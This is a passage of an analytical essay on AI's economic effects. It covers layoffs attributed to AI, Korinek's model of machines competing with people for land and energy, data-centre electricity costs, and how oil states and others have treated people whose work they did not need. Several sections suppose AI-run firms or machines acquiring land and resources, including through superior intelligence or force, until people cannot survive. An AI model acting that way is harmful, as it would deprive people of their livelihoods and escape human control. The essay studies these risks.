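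Plans like that one also show why the count is a poor guide to what has already happened. Challenger records announcements, which companies may take years to carry out, or never carry out. The count also relies on the reasons employers give, which they have motives to distort. A company whose sales are falling may prefer to tell investors that it is becoming more efficient. Fairlie and Wu quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who calls AI a convenient scapegoat and says that until December 2025 it wasn't good enough to do the jobs firms were cutting. He invests in technology companies, so he has a motive too. Other employers may keep quiet about AI to avoid bad publicity. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports a sensible test from Challenger and the data company Lightcast: a layoff plan should name the work that AI changes.

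The Challenger count of job cuts blamed on AI also leaves out jobs that firms never fill, even though slower hiring is the main effect in the payroll data. The count is small compared with ordinary turnover, since American employers lay off well over a million people in a typical month. From 2025 to 2026, cuts that employers blamed on AI rose by 160 per cent, while total announced cuts fell by 41 per cent. The Challenger figures are therefore better evidence of how employers talk about AI than of how many people have lost their jobs to it.

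### How far machines have reached physical work

AGI as defined here would also do physical work, where machines have made much less progress. In 2026, the growth of AI has increased the demand for manual labour. American factories added 101,000 jobs between January and October after cutting 113,000 in 2025, and construction firms added 95,000 after cutting 4,000. The Straits Times attributes part of these gains to the data-centre boom. In October, spending on building data centres reached an annual rate of $105.2 billion, nearly double the rate a year earlier.

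This resembles the stage in Kording and Marinescu's simulations when cheap intelligence makes manual workers more valuable. The effect may not last, because many of the construction jobs end when the buildings are finished.

Warehouses are among the most automated workplaces, but they still need many people. Amazon announced in 2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot. The Business Times' *US firms announce fewest October job cuts in three years* (2026) reports that Amazon planned to hire 300,000 people for the 2026 holiday season. The delivery company UPS planned to hire another 100,000. Because these jobs are temporary, they show that people are still the easiest way to handle a busy month, but they are much weaker evidence of how many permanent workers the robots have replaced.

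Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities. Transport companies announced 45,685 job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, up from 16,777 a year earlier, but that total doesn't show how many were related to self-driving vehicles. The extent of automation varies even more from place to place in farming. Machines took over most field work in rich countries long before AI, and robots now milk cows on many dairy farms. In developing countries, a large part of the workforce still farms, and Kirti counts this among the work AI affects least.

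Health care has been the main source of new American jobs, accounting for more than a third of those added in 2026 as an ageing population needed more care. Hiring on that scale suggests that robots aren't yet replacing nurses and carers in large numbers, though machines may be taking over some of their tasks. Procter & Gamble's plan better indicates where physical automation may go next, because it concerns people who make and move goods, but the cuts run to 2030.

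### Signs that wages were heading for subsistence

These data can rule out one claim, that a general collapse of work or pay has already begun in the United States. They can't show whether it would follow AGI, because people can still move to work that machines do badly. Rising wages would not settle the question either, as Korinek and Suh's example showed. Four measurements would be more informative:

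| Measurement | Late 2026, United States | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Real wages falling in most occupations | Hourly pay up 3.1%, prices up 3.8% | Inflation or a recession |
| Labour share falling | Capital's share recently at 44% by one measure | Weaker unions, or firms with more market power |
| Displaced workers finding no comparable work | Unemployment at 4.1%, which leaves out the pay in new jobs | A recession, or the decline of one region |
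| Machines building machines with little human labour | Factories and construction firms still hiring | Parts made by workers abroad |

Real wages would have to fall for several years, for plumbers and carers as well as programmers, before automation became the most likely explanation. Output would help distinguish automation from a recession, because wages and output weaken together in a recession, while in models where machines push wages below subsistence, output grows quickly as pay falls. If labour's share of income dropped by several percentage points a year during such growth, that would be a much stronger warning than the slow decline of recent decades.

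To learn what happens to displaced workers, researchers would have to follow individuals for years after they lose their jobs. A bookkeeper who earned $30 an hour and now earns $18 in a shop no longer counts as unemployed, but her hourly pay has fallen by 40 per cent. If most people who lost jobs exposed to automation took similar pay cuts, and if pay in shops then began to fall as more of them arrived, the remaining human work would be failing to absorb them. Payroll data can miss this because it doesn't cover workers who move to firms outside the sample.

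The Canaries Dashboard, an existing tracker, could show an earlier sign. It follows monthly employment by age and exposure to AI, as described in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026). If the employment gap spread from people in their early twenties to experienced workers, and firms began dismissing people as well as hiring fewer, AI would be replacing skills that have so far protected workers.

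Nobody yet publishes a regular count of the human labour that goes into building a robot or a data centre, from the mine to the finished machine. Such a count would be useful because in models of falling wages, machines can multiply without people. Suppose a robot takes 500 hours of human work to build, at $30 an hour. Its price can't stay below $15,000, and building a million more would take 500 million hours of work. If each robot took only 5 hours, its labour would cost $150, and a shortage of workers would do little to limit how many robots firms could build. This could happen while wages were still rising, so the count might give earlier warning than wages would.

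## Whether AI would price people out of land and energy

Machines that could multiply without human labour would still need land, energy and raw materials, which people need for food and shelter. If machines, or the firms that run them, could outbid people for these resources, people might be unable to afford enough to live on, even if no one stole from them. Barnett's argument about wages relies on a shortage of such resources, but it treats machines mainly as workers. In an earlier model by Korinek, machines also consume what the economy produces, so they compete with people for it.

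### Two populations on the same land

Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, describes people and machines in the same terms. Both supply labour, and both absorb resources to maintain themselves and multiply. A population grows if its members get more than their upkeep costs, and shrinks if they get less. In the simplest version, output is

Y = T^α (A_h L_h + A_m L_m)^(1−α)

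where L_h and L_m are the numbers of humans and machines, and A_h and A_m are how much work each human or machine does. T is a fixed amount of land, energy or anything else that nobody can produce, and α is the share of output that goes to its owners.

In an invented example, T is 100 hectares and α is a half. A person needs 1 unit of output a year to live. A machine does the same work but needs only 0.1. The populations then settle at these levels:

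| Who owns the land | People | Machines | Output | Wage of a person or machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, before machines exist | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0.50 |
| People | 278 | 2,222 | 500 | 0.10 |
| People and machines, half each | 203 | 5,559 | 759 | 0.07 |
| Machines | 0 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.05 |

People today don't keep having children until the food runs out, so the second column is best read as the number of people the economy could keep alive.

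If people own all the land, a machine earns only its upkeep. Korinek says one can think of such machines either as human property or as "emancipated but broke". A person needs 1 to survive, and gets 0.1 in wages and, on average, 0.9 in rent. The land supports almost three times as many people as it did without machines. If machines own all the land, all the rent goes into maintaining and building machines. A person could then earn only 0.05, and nobody survives. Wages are too low to live on in both cases, so people's survival depends on who gets the rent.

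Machines don't always compete with people in this way. If a machine in the example needed more than 0.5 units of upkeep, it would cost more than it produced, and human landowners would do best with no machines at all. Korinek's general condition for this is

(1 − α) A_m/s_m < A_h/s_h

where s_m and s_h are the upkeep of a machine and a person. Past that threshold, machines help people who own the land and endanger people who don't.

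The last row of the table also describes an economy with no human customers. It produces ten times as much as the original human economy, and machines absorb everything. Korinek therefore rejects the idea that businesses will always need people to buy their goods. In *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)* (2019), he estimates how much of American output machines already absorb. Household consumption took 68 per cent of output in 2018, and investment, which he counts as the machines' share, took 18 per cent. He thinks this badly understates their share, because companies record most of their AI spending as a running cost. But investment also includes new houses and bakers' ovens, which exist to serve people. The estimate shows how much an economy can spend on equipment, but it is not evidence that machines have begun to produce for themselves.

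### Keeping the land in human hands

As machines become ever more productive, Korinek concludes, both the marginal product of human labour and the number of humans tend to zero. He allows three exceptions:

- People keep all the property.
- Machines have no use for any of the scarce inputs that go into what people consume.
- Human labour remains essential for something that machines need.

If humans owned all the property in the example, the rent would keep the owners alive, but human wages would still fall. If machines did ten times as much work for the same upkeep, the human wage would fall from 0.1 to 0.01, while the rent would rise enough for the land to support about nine times as many people. A person without land would starve sooner.

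The condition also seems stricter than necessary. If people kept half of the land while machines improved tenfold, the number of people the economy could support would rise from 203 to about 1,890, because half of a growing rent buys more food. For people to die out, machines must go on acquiring land. *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek, 2018) lists ways this could happen. Machines might accumulate resources lawfully because they are more productive or more patient, or get them through superior intelligence or force. A machine that reinvests everything is an extreme version of the saver in the earlier two-household example. A person who sells a field to pay a hospital bill may never be able to buy it back.

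No AI system can currently own land, which favours people. But a company can, and an AI could run the company and keep spending its profits on more machines. The shareholders would legally own the land, but its rent would pay for machines. Salib and Goldstein, as well as Assadi, want AI systems to own property because they think it would make people safer from attack. In Korinek's model, the same reform would remove a protection for people, so anyone who favours it has to explain how people would keep enough land.

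Korinek suggests a "human reservation", which would give people property with restricted rights. A ban on selling land to machines, for example, would have much the same benefits and drawbacks as a ban on selling supershares. He also suggests a regular subsistence income for everyone and steering technology in directions that help people.

The rival bidders might also be human. According to Darden Ideas to Action, a magazine of the University of Virginia's business school, Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz considered a future in which the richest people enhance their minds and bodies until they are in effect a separate species. They would then outbid ordinary people for resources, and a law that allowed only humans to own property would not prevent it.

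### Would machines want what people need?

A data centre doesn't need fertile soil or mild weather. If machines could draw their power from deserts, the open sea or space, they would have little reason to buy farmland, and its price could not rise far above the cost of using those places instead. The exception is therefore fairly plausible as long as such places are cheap to use and have room to spare.

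Energy is hard to separate from food, because solar panels and wheat both need sunlit ground, and farming needs fuel for ploughing, pumping water and making fertiliser. In a recent lecture, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek said he expects wages to fall faster than energy prices, which would make food harder to afford even if it became cheaper. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an extreme, fictional scenario in which farming becomes less profitable than covering the fields with solar panels, region by region, and most people starve within a few years of the world abandoning agriculture. It doesn't estimate how many machines this would take. Barnett also expects AI to raise land prices, but only once there are vastly more machines than today.

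Land could also become more expensive because people themselves have more money to spend on it. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, models an economy where people buy automated goods, land and everything else. Land rents are proportional to what people have left after paying for the automated goods. Suppose people spend 40 of every 100 units of the economy's resources on automated goods. If automation cuts this to 10, the remainder grows from 60 to 90 and land rents rise by half. If the goods get cheaper but people buy so many more that they still spend 40, rents don't change, and if they spend more than 40, rents fall.

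Song's paper discloses that AI tools helped extensively with the derivations and that the proofs still need a final human check, though this result is simple bookkeeping. The model doesn't include machines bidding on their own account, so it doesn't address Korinek's argument. It does show why ownership matters more than the average. If land and other goods are weighted equally, a person with average purchasing power and no land can afford only half as much land to live on as the average person.

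### Would machines need people?

If machines needed something that only people could make, people would be paid to make it, and their pay would rise with the number of machines. Today, machines need people to mine copper, build chip factories and repair cooling systems, which is why the data-centre boom has created work for electricians and builders.

AGI would remove that dependence, except for work that the law reserves for people. If a government required a human signature on every building permit, for example, machines that obeyed the law would need people to sign. But a few thousand people might be enough, and the rest of humanity would have nothing to sell. Demand for human musicians or nurses doesn't help here either, because it comes from people, not machines. This exception best describes the present, but it is the least plausible once machines can do physical work.

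### Could people ignore the AI economy?

People could still work for each other even if no machine would hire them. A farmer could feed a doctor in exchange for treatment, just as they would without AI. *Can homo sapiens sustain an economy parallel to AI's*, a question on the forum LessWrong, asks whether "traditional people" could live this way if the advanced economy respected their property but wanted nothing from them. A reply suggests the Old Order Amish as the closest precedent, because they avoid much modern technology and trade mostly among themselves.

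A separate economy would have to hold on to several things:

| Requirement | What people would use it for | How they could lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Food, water and housing | Others outbid them, or members sell |
| Energy | Heating, ploughing, fertiliser | AI-run firms buy the fuel or the sites that produce power |
| Tools | Farm machinery, medicines, spare parts | Suppliers stop making them for such a small market |
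| Skills | Farming, medicine, repairs | Nobody pays to train the next generation |
| Legal protection | Keeping title to land and stopping pollution | Courts stop hearing their claims |

For most goods, members of a community wouldn't have to coordinate to avoid trading with outsiders. People who have nothing that outsiders want can't buy from them, so they will trade with their neighbours. Land is the exception, because outsiders do want it. Each owner could gain by selling, but each sale would leave the community with less to live on. The community would therefore need a rule against selling land, much like Korinek's reservation.

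Some outside trade would also be worth keeping. A village that sold a little land for a lifetime's supply of vaccines might be much better off. A completely isolated community would have to make all its own drugs and spare parts, which a small population could not do well.

Legal protection of land doesn't help people who own none. Imagine a village of 100 families living on 1,000 hectares. Ten of the families own 100 hectares each. Each owner farms 10 hectares and rents the rest to nine tenant families, who farm 10 hectares each. Every 10 hectares yields 20 tonnes of grain a year, and a family needs 12 tonnes to eat and to exchange for other necessities. Each tenant family pays 6 tonnes a year in rent. An AI-run power company then offers the owners the equivalent of 30 tonnes a year for every 10 hectares it can cover with solar panels. The owners accept for all the land they had rented to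 tenants.

| Tonnes of grain, or the equivalent | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rent for 10 hectares | 6 | 30 |
| Income of a landowning family | 74 | 290 |
| Income of a tenant family after rent | 14 | 0 |
| Income of the whole village | 2,000 | 2,900 |

The tenants can't match the offer even with their entire harvest. They still have their tools and skills and are free to trade with each other, but none of them has food to sell. They could offer to work for the landowners, who would pay no more than a robot costs unless they wanted human company or felt generous. Village income has risen by 45 per cent, and nobody has broken a contract. Sen's landless labourers starved in much the same way, near plentiful food they could not buy.

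If each of the 100 families had owned 10 hectares, each could have chosen between a harvest of 20 tonnes and a rent of 30. The fallback works well for people with land, who need it least. Even they could have trouble if a government taxed the rental value of land to fund public support. A tax of half that value would take 15 of the 20 tonnes grown by a family that farmed its own land, and the family would go hungry unless enough of the money came back to it.

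The Amish are only weak evidence that the fallback would work. They show that a community can reject much of its neighbours' technology and prosper, but they compete for land with buyers such as other farmers and housebuilders, who have not yet pushed prices so high that farming cannot continue.

### Electricity bills

AI already competes with households for electricity. American data centres, which also run ordinary internet services, used 58 terawatt-hours in 2014 and 176 in 2023, about 4.4 per cent of the country's electricity that year, according to Tom's Guide's *AI data centers are hiking electric bills for millions*. The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projects that their share will reach 6.7 to 12 per cent by 2028.

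Residential electricity prices rose 7.1 per cent in 2025, more than twice the rate of inflation, according to Consumer Reports. Data centres are only part of the reason. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, from the Center on Global Energy Policy, finds that prices roughly followed inflation from 2019 to 2024 and attributes the 2025 jump to a mix of regional causes.

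Researchers who have tried to isolate the effect of data centres on electricity prices mostly find a small one. *Who Pays for Growth?* (Meeks, Pless and colleagues, 2026) links data centre openings between 2010 and 2024 to the prices charged by electricity companies, and estimates that a new data centre raises residential rates by 2.1 per cent. The rise was smaller where the extra demand made fuller use of existing equipment. Rana, Kaps and Netessine studied 42 utilities from 2020 to 2025 and found that data centres added $1.70 per megawatt-hour to household prices, about 4 per cent of the total increase over the period, according to Market Business News' *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices*. A household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month would pay $1.70 more, on a bill of about $183 at the July 2026 price of 18.31 cents per kilowatt-hour (EconoTimes,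 *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%*, 2026).

Researchers at EPRI, an institute funded largely by power companies, estimate that doubling data-centre capacity lowered residential electricity prices by 3.5 per cent for a given level of demand. A grid costs much the same to maintain whether or not it is busy, so an extra customer can reduce what everyone else pays towards it. But the study covers data centres from 2015 to 2024, before the sharp price rises of 2025.

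Households near strained grids have done worse. A Cornell University study of four large grids found that data centres raised wholesale prices in 2025 by nearly 20 per cent in the southern San Francisco Bay Area and nearly 17 per cent around Dallas, according to CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income*. Household bills rose by less because they also cover local wires and other services. The study also found that data centres were responsible for $8.25 billion of the cost of new grid infrastructure in 2025 but paid only about $3 billion, because the usual formulas divide costs by past consumption, which excludes data centres that haven't been built yet.

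This affects poorer households most. Kantra, in *AI data centers leave households paying billions in grid costs*, reports from the same study that the share of households spending more than 6 per cent of their income on energy rose 76 per cent more in rural areas than in cities.

How a region pays its generators also affects household bills. ITIF, a think tank that favours technological growth, points out in *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers and What to Do About Them* that utilities in some regions pay generators in advance to be available, based on forecasts of demand. Households there can pay more before a data centre is even built. PJM, the grid operator for 67 million people in the eastern United States, holds auctions for this purpose, and Tom's Guide reports that auction prices rose by about 1,000 per cent in two years. Fortune (2026) reports that PJM expects consumer costs to rise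 by $6.3 billion over three years, mostly because of data centres. Spread evenly, that would be about $94 a person. ITIF is right that changing the rules could prevent some of these costs, but the rules raise costs only because demand has outrun supply.

### Chips, water and land

AI also competes with consumers for memory chips. Manufacturers have shifted production towards AI servers, which leaves fewer chips for phones and home computers and makes those devices more expensive. In December 2025, the American company Micron announced that it would stop selling memory under its consumer brand, Crucial, to serve larger customers. A more expensive laptop is a nuisance for most people but a bigger problem for someone who needs one to earn a living. Unlike the supply of land, the supply of chips can grow if manufacturers build more factories.

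A separate Cornell study's upper estimate is that U.S. data centers could use as much water as 10 million Americans, about 3 per cent of the population, by the end of the decade (Water News Network, *U.S. Data Centers Could Consume as Much Water as 10 Million Americans*). Inside Climate News' *'It's Not Too Late'* adds that the amount depends on how fast the industry expands. Even that small a national share could cause a serious shortage in a dry county.

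Local opposition to data centres has grown with their number. The Rockefeller Institute (2026) lists noise, water use, pressure on the grid and higher bills among residents' complaints, while supporters point to jobs and tax revenue. Energy Analytics' *Rising Electricity Rates* cites polls in which the share of people blaming data centres for higher electricity prices rose from 28 per cent in summer 2025 to 53 per cent a year later. The rise is better evidence of public anger than of higher prices, and Energy Analytics argues that data centres aren't the main cause. Anger can still protect households, because voters can change the rules on who pays. Six states have recently set special terms for very large users of electricity. In March 2026, seven technology companies signed a voluntary pledge to pay for the power plants and grid upgrades that their data centres need.

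### How far this is from Korinek's model

Demand for electricity has also led to new supply. Meta is building a data centre that needs about 2.2 gigawatts, roughly twice what New Orleans uses at its peak. *How AI Could Be Raising Your Energy Bill* (Harvard Magazine, 2025) reports that this will require $3 billion of new power plants and transmission lines before the end of the decade. Fortune notes that many of the generators coming online to meet such demand are more efficient than older ones, but warns this may not continue. Kantra reports that data centres could also reduce the need for expensive upgrades by using less electricity during just 22 peak hours a year.

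In Korinek's model, the supply of T is fixed. American grids are mostly short of capacity to generate and carry power, which companies can add in a few years. Present prices are therefore evidence of what happens when demand rises faster than firms can build, but much weaker evidence of what would happen if firms ran out of places to build.

The effect is also much smaller for American households, which pay a few dollars more a month, than for the tenants in the invented village, whose rent was larger than their harvest. Data centres still earn most of their money by serving people and businesses that people own, so much of the centres' present demand for electricity would disappear if households became too poor to pay for AI services. In the model, demand would continue because machines produce for each other.

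The comparison could change if data centres keep growing. Their electricity use grew by about 13 per cent a year between 2014 and 2023, and at that rate they would use as much by about 2048 as the whole United States used in 2023. Power companies would have 25 years to build more capacity. Higher prices would seriously strain people on low incomes only if supply fell far behind demand or if new power stations took land that people needed for food.

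## How governments have treated people whose work they did not need

Drago and Laine use the example of oil states to argue that a government looks after people less when it doesn't need their work and taxes. Research on oil states only partly supports this argument. Historical evidence also comes from periods when workers became scarce and from how governments treat people who cannot work.

### Oil and democracy

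A ruler who sells oil can keep taxes low, so people may have less reason to demand a say in how he spends the money. He can also buy support with public jobs and pay for a larger police force. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, trace this theory, later summed up in the slogan "no representation without taxation", to a 1970 essay on Iran.

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested the theory on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He examined whether a state's fuel exports, as a share of its output, predicted its democracy score five years later on a scale from 0 to 10. He controlled for its earlier score, its income, the Muslim share of its population and OECD membership. A state that relied on oil as heavily as Kuwait or Nigeria did in the 1990s, when fuel exports were about 45 per cent of output, scored about 1.5 points lower than it otherwise would have. Exports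 of food and other crops had no such effect, which fits the theory because farming employs many people and most of the money from it goes to private owners.

The estimated damage was greater in poor countries. A new oilfield exporting $10 billion a year would cause a loss of 0.93 points in a country of 20 million people with an income of $800 a person, but only 0.16 points if the income was $8,000 a person.

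Ross's own checks also give reasons for caution. When he allowed for whatever else the states of the Arabian Peninsula had in common, the estimated effect of oil shrank by about 60 per cent. When he compared each country only with itself at other times, the effect was no longer statistically significant. That comparison matters because a country's history could explain both its dictatorship and its dependence on oil.

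In their 2011 study, *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries from 1800 to 2006 and found no evidence that resource wealth made them less democratic. They judged that 45 of the 53 states that relied on natural resources had either gained politically or felt no effect.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that the link between oil income and democracy depends on the period. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies kept most of the profit from oil in poor countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil income became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it became democracies at more than twice the rate of countries with it. The ratio was five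 to one when Andersen and Ross counted only countries with at least $500 of oil income per person as oil producers. They also objected to the count of 53 states because, although many of those states became more democratic, countries without oil democratised further in the same years.

Later work has not settled the dispute. Lall filled gaps in the data with statistical estimates and sided with Andersen and Ross. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, combined the results of earlier studies and found that oil was linked to less democracy overall, though the link varied by region and type of institution. In a review of the field, Ross (2015) reported robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. Smith and Waldner think any oil curse is mostly confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and point out that Latin American oil producers have become democratic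 since the early 1980s. There is good evidence that oil money has helped some dictators stay in power since about 1980, but it doesn't support a general rule that oil money destroys democracy.

Falling oil income provides another test. In *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022) studied 36 countries whose oil production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 were more democratic. After 15 years, their democracy scores had risen by about 9 points out of 100 relative to the trend among oil producers, and by about 13 points in countries that peaked after 1980. Government revenue fell, while elections became more competitive and protests for democracy increased.

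This is consistent with governments listening to people whose taxes they need. But a ruler with less money also has less to spend on soldiers and supporters, and the study can't fully separate these explanations. Democracy scores also don't measure livelihoods, since a government can deny people a vote and still feed, educate and care for them well.

### Four states with oil or diamonds

Norway, Kuwait, Botswana and Equatorial Guinea have all drawn large revenues from natural resources, with very different results for their people.

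| | Norway | Kuwait | Botswana | Equatorial Guinea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main resource | Oil and gas | Oil | Diamonds | Oil and gas |
| Its rough share of government revenue | 30% | 90% | A third | 80% |
| Income per person, adjusted for prices | $69,000 | $57,000 | $15,000 | $11,000 |
| Average schooling of adults | 13 years | 7 years | 10 years | 8 years |
| Life expectancy | 83 | 80 | 66 | 61 |
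| Political rights and civil liberties, out of 100 | 99 | 31 | 75 | 5 |

The figures for income, schooling and life expectancy are the United Nations Development Programme's estimates for 2022. The last row is the 2025 rating by Freedom House, an American research organisation. The revenue shares change with prices and production. Kuwait's schooling figure includes migrants, so it is a poor measure of how well the state educates its own citizens.

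At the height of its oil boom, Equatorial Guinea was much richer than Botswana, yet its people still die younger. Botswana has the longer life expectancy despite one of the world's worst HIV epidemics, partly because its government began providing free treatment in 2002.

Whether a country had elections before it found oil or diamonds may explain more. Norway had an elected parliament for 155 years before it struck oil in 1969. Botswana held its first national election in 1965, two years before prospectors found its first large diamond deposit, and its people had long been able to criticise their chiefs in village assemblies. In Equatorial Guinea, Teodoro Obiang seized power from his uncle, another dictator, in 1979. He was in power when large oil deposits were discovered in the 1990s, and was still president three decades later.

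Kuwait falls in between. Before oil, its rulers needed money from the merchants, who could demand influence in return. Ross cites research by Jill Crystal, which found that oil made the rulers less accountable to the merchants. The 1962 constitution created an elected parliament, but the emir dissolved it in May 2024 and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years.

A study of 12 countries by Masi and Ricciuti also suggests that earlier institutions matter. They compared each country with a weighted average of countries that had similar histories but no oil shock. In most cases oil reduced democracy in the long run, but not where democracy had already been strong.

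There are exceptions in both directions. Timor-Leste became independent in 2002 with weak institutions and came to depend heavily on oil, but it has kept holding competitive elections. Venezuela had been under elected governments for 40 years when Hugo Chávez took office, but its democracy still broke down.

In Guyana, a newer case, ExxonMobil discovered oil in 2015, and oil now provides over 37 per cent of government revenue. After losing a confidence vote in 2018, the government delayed an election for over a year and then took five months to accept defeat. Swenson and Schmoll (2026), in *Ballots over Barrels*, blame a winner-take-all political system and old ethnic divisions rather than oil. Guyana had disputed elections long before the discovery, which supports their view. But the politicians who tried to stay in office knew the oil money was coming, which may have given them more reason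 to try.

Even fairly good institutions may not protect a minority whose work the state doesn't need. Botswana's government moved San people, traditionally hunter-gatherers, out of the Central Kalahari Game Reserve in 1997 and 2002. In 2006 the High Court ruled that the state had wrongly deprived them of land they lawfully occupied, but that it could stop providing services there, including water.

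### Citizens and migrants in the Gulf

Kuwait does not need its citizens' taxes, and it supports them generously. It charges them no income tax, provides free schooling and health care, and employs most of those who work. In early 2011, as protests spread across the Arab world, the emir gave every citizen 1,000 dinars (about $3,500 at the time) and over a year of free basic food. The official reason was a national anniversary, but fear of unrest was probably another.

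Migrants do most of the work in Kuwait's private sector. About two-thirds of the country's residents are foreigners, as are nearly nine in ten in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Under the sponsorship system, or kafala, a migrant's right to stay depends on an employer. Someone who leaves a job without permission can lose that right and face deportation. Migrants can't vote, few can become citizens, and most have to go home when they stop working.

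Gulf governments treat citizens better than migrants, even though the migrants' work is worth more. This is partly because individual migrants are easy to replace. A hypothetical builder might add $1,000 a month to a firm's output, while a thousand people abroad would take his job for $300. Although the firm needs builders, it can easily replace him, so he has little bargaining power unless he can work elsewhere or builders become scarce.

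Outside pressure has brought some improvement. As Qatar prepared to host the 2022 football World Cup, it let most migrants change jobs without their employer's permission and set a minimum wage of 1,000 riyals a month, about $275. Employers also had to provide food and housing or pay an allowance for them. The reforms made it easier for migrants to leave an employer but gave them no say in the law.

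Citizens can lose state support if the government revokes their citizenship. Since 2024 Kuwait has revoked the citizenship of tens of thousands of people, many of them women who had become Kuwaiti by marriage. It also has a large stateless population, the Bidoon, many of whose families have lived there for generations without the full benefits of citizens. Kuwait is therefore evidence that a state can support people whose work it doesn't need, but also that it can later exclude some of them.

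### When workers became scarce

If people gain power when others need their work, they should gain more of it when workers are scarce. The Black Death, which killed between a third and a half of Europe's people around 1350, seems at first to confirm this. England's Parliament tried to hold wages at their old level with the Statute of Labourers of 1351, but employers still competed for workers, and real wages roughly doubled over the following century. By 1500, serfdom, under which peasants owed labour to a lord and could not freely leave, had almost disappeared from England.

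In much of eastern Europe, peasants instead became less free. From the fifteenth century, lords in Poland, Prussia and other lands east of the Elbe demanded more unpaid labour and restricted peasants' movement. Russia finished binding its peasants by law in 1649 and freed them only in 1861. The historian Robert Brenner used this contrast to argue that population alone could not explain what happened to peasants, and that their ability to resist their lords mattered more. The comparison is imperfect because eastern serfdom tightened long after the plague, when lords could also profit by exporting grain to the west.

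The economist Evsey Domar explained in 1970 why scarce labour might lead to serfdom. Suppose a peasant can grow 20 sacks of grain a year on free land or on a lord's estate. He won't work for the lord for less than 20 sacks, which leaves the lord nothing. If the law ties him to the estate, the lord can take 8 sacks and leave him 12. Domar concluded that free land, free peasants and landowners who live without working cannot all coexist. Where land is scarce and people are plentiful, a landowner has no need for serfs, because hungry people will work for low wages.

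Domar recognised that his hypothesis was incomplete, since governments had to be willing and able to tie peasants down, and England did not restore serfdom after the plague. Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky addressed this in *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (2011). In their model, an employer pays a worker if a task succeeds and can punish him if it fails. The employer can also spend money on coercion, such as guards, which makes it worse for the worker to refuse the job. The employer adds coercion until

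χ′(g) = a

where g is the amount of coercion, χ′(g) is the cost of a little more of it, and a is the worker's effort, measured as the chance that the task succeeds. The two sides are equal because coercion lowers the wage the employer must promise, but he saves that money only when the task succeeds. Coercion therefore pays best when he wants a lot of effort.

When labor is scarce, each worker's output is worth more, so the employer wants more effort and uses more coercion. But scarcity can also improve what the worker could get by leaving, which makes effort harder to extract and coercion less worthwhile. In a simple case, suppose a plague adds 10 to the value of a peasant's output. If a growing town adds 15 to what he could get by running away, coercion falls. If there is no town nearby and he could get only 3 more by leaving, coercion rises.

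The model gives a plausible reason why stronger towns in the west could have helped peasants there, but it doesn't prove that towns made the difference. It does show that people can be coerced because their work is needed. Scarce workers gained freedom where they had somewhere else to go and rulers could not or would not stop them.

### Support for people who do not work

Democracies spend large amounts on people who no longer work or never could. OECD countries spend an average of about 8 per cent of their output on public pensions. Some recipients have never contributed, such as people with severe disabilities from birth.

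Votes seem to be part of the reason. Between 2016 and 2020 the British government froze most benefits for people of working age, while raising the state pension by at least 2.5 per cent a year. Pensioners do less paid work than the people whose benefits were frozen, but they are more likely to vote. If support depended only on the value of people's work, one would expect working-age benefits to have risen faster than pensions.

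Past work affects how much support Americans receive from the government. In 2025 the average retired worker on Social Security received about $2,000 a month. Supplemental Security Income (SSI), which helps poor people who are elderly, blind or disabled whether or not they have ever worked, paid a single person at most $967 a month in federal money, about three-quarters of the official poverty line. People with more than $2,000 in countable savings were ineligible, a limit unchanged since 1989. American voters may see Social Security retirement benefits as earned and SSI as charity.

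Nazi Germany shows what can happen when people who cannot work lose the protection of both votes and norms. Propaganda portrayed disabled people as a burden on those who worked. In 1940 and 1941 doctors and officials gassed about 70,000 patients from hospitals and care homes. Hitler halted the gassings after public protests, including a sermon by the Catholic bishop Clemens von Galen, but staff went on killing patients by starvation and drugs. Public morality restrained even this government somewhat, though far too little to save most of its victims. The Nazis had an ideology of racial purity as well as economic motives, so the victims' inability to work only partly explains the killings.

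Those who argue that support depends on work can fairly answer the example of pensioners by pointing out that workers pay for pensions and help to defend them. Suppose 75 workers earn 100 each and support 25 pensioners at 40 each. The pensions take about 13 per cent of wages, and the workers have reasons to pay, since many have elderly parents and most expect to grow old. If only 5 people still work, supporting the other 95 at the same rate takes 3,800, while wages total 500. The owners of capital would have to pay nearly all of the support, and they might never expect to need it themselves.

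Workers can also defend pensions by refusing to work. In late 1995 the French government tried to make public employees work longer for a full pension. Railway and other transport workers went on strike for weeks, which retired people could not have done, and the government withdrew the plan. Strikes only partly explain why governments support people who don't work, since pensioners can vote and disabled people receive support without the power to disrupt much. But pensions have always been supported by a large working population.

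### How far the comparisons carry over to AI

The oil evidence is most useful as a warning about political power. Andersen and Ross argue that oil became a danger to democracy once governments collected the profits themselves. AI profits now go mainly to private companies, but a government that owned the AI systems would collect the profits itself. Many oil states became more democratic after their revenue declined, and a government with AI profits might never go through such a decline.

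Norway and Botswana give some reason to expect that a country with working courts and elections would share its wealth from AI. But even Norway's government gets most of its revenue from sources other than oil, including taxes on its people's work and spending. Neither example shows that democracy can last when the state needs almost nobody's work.

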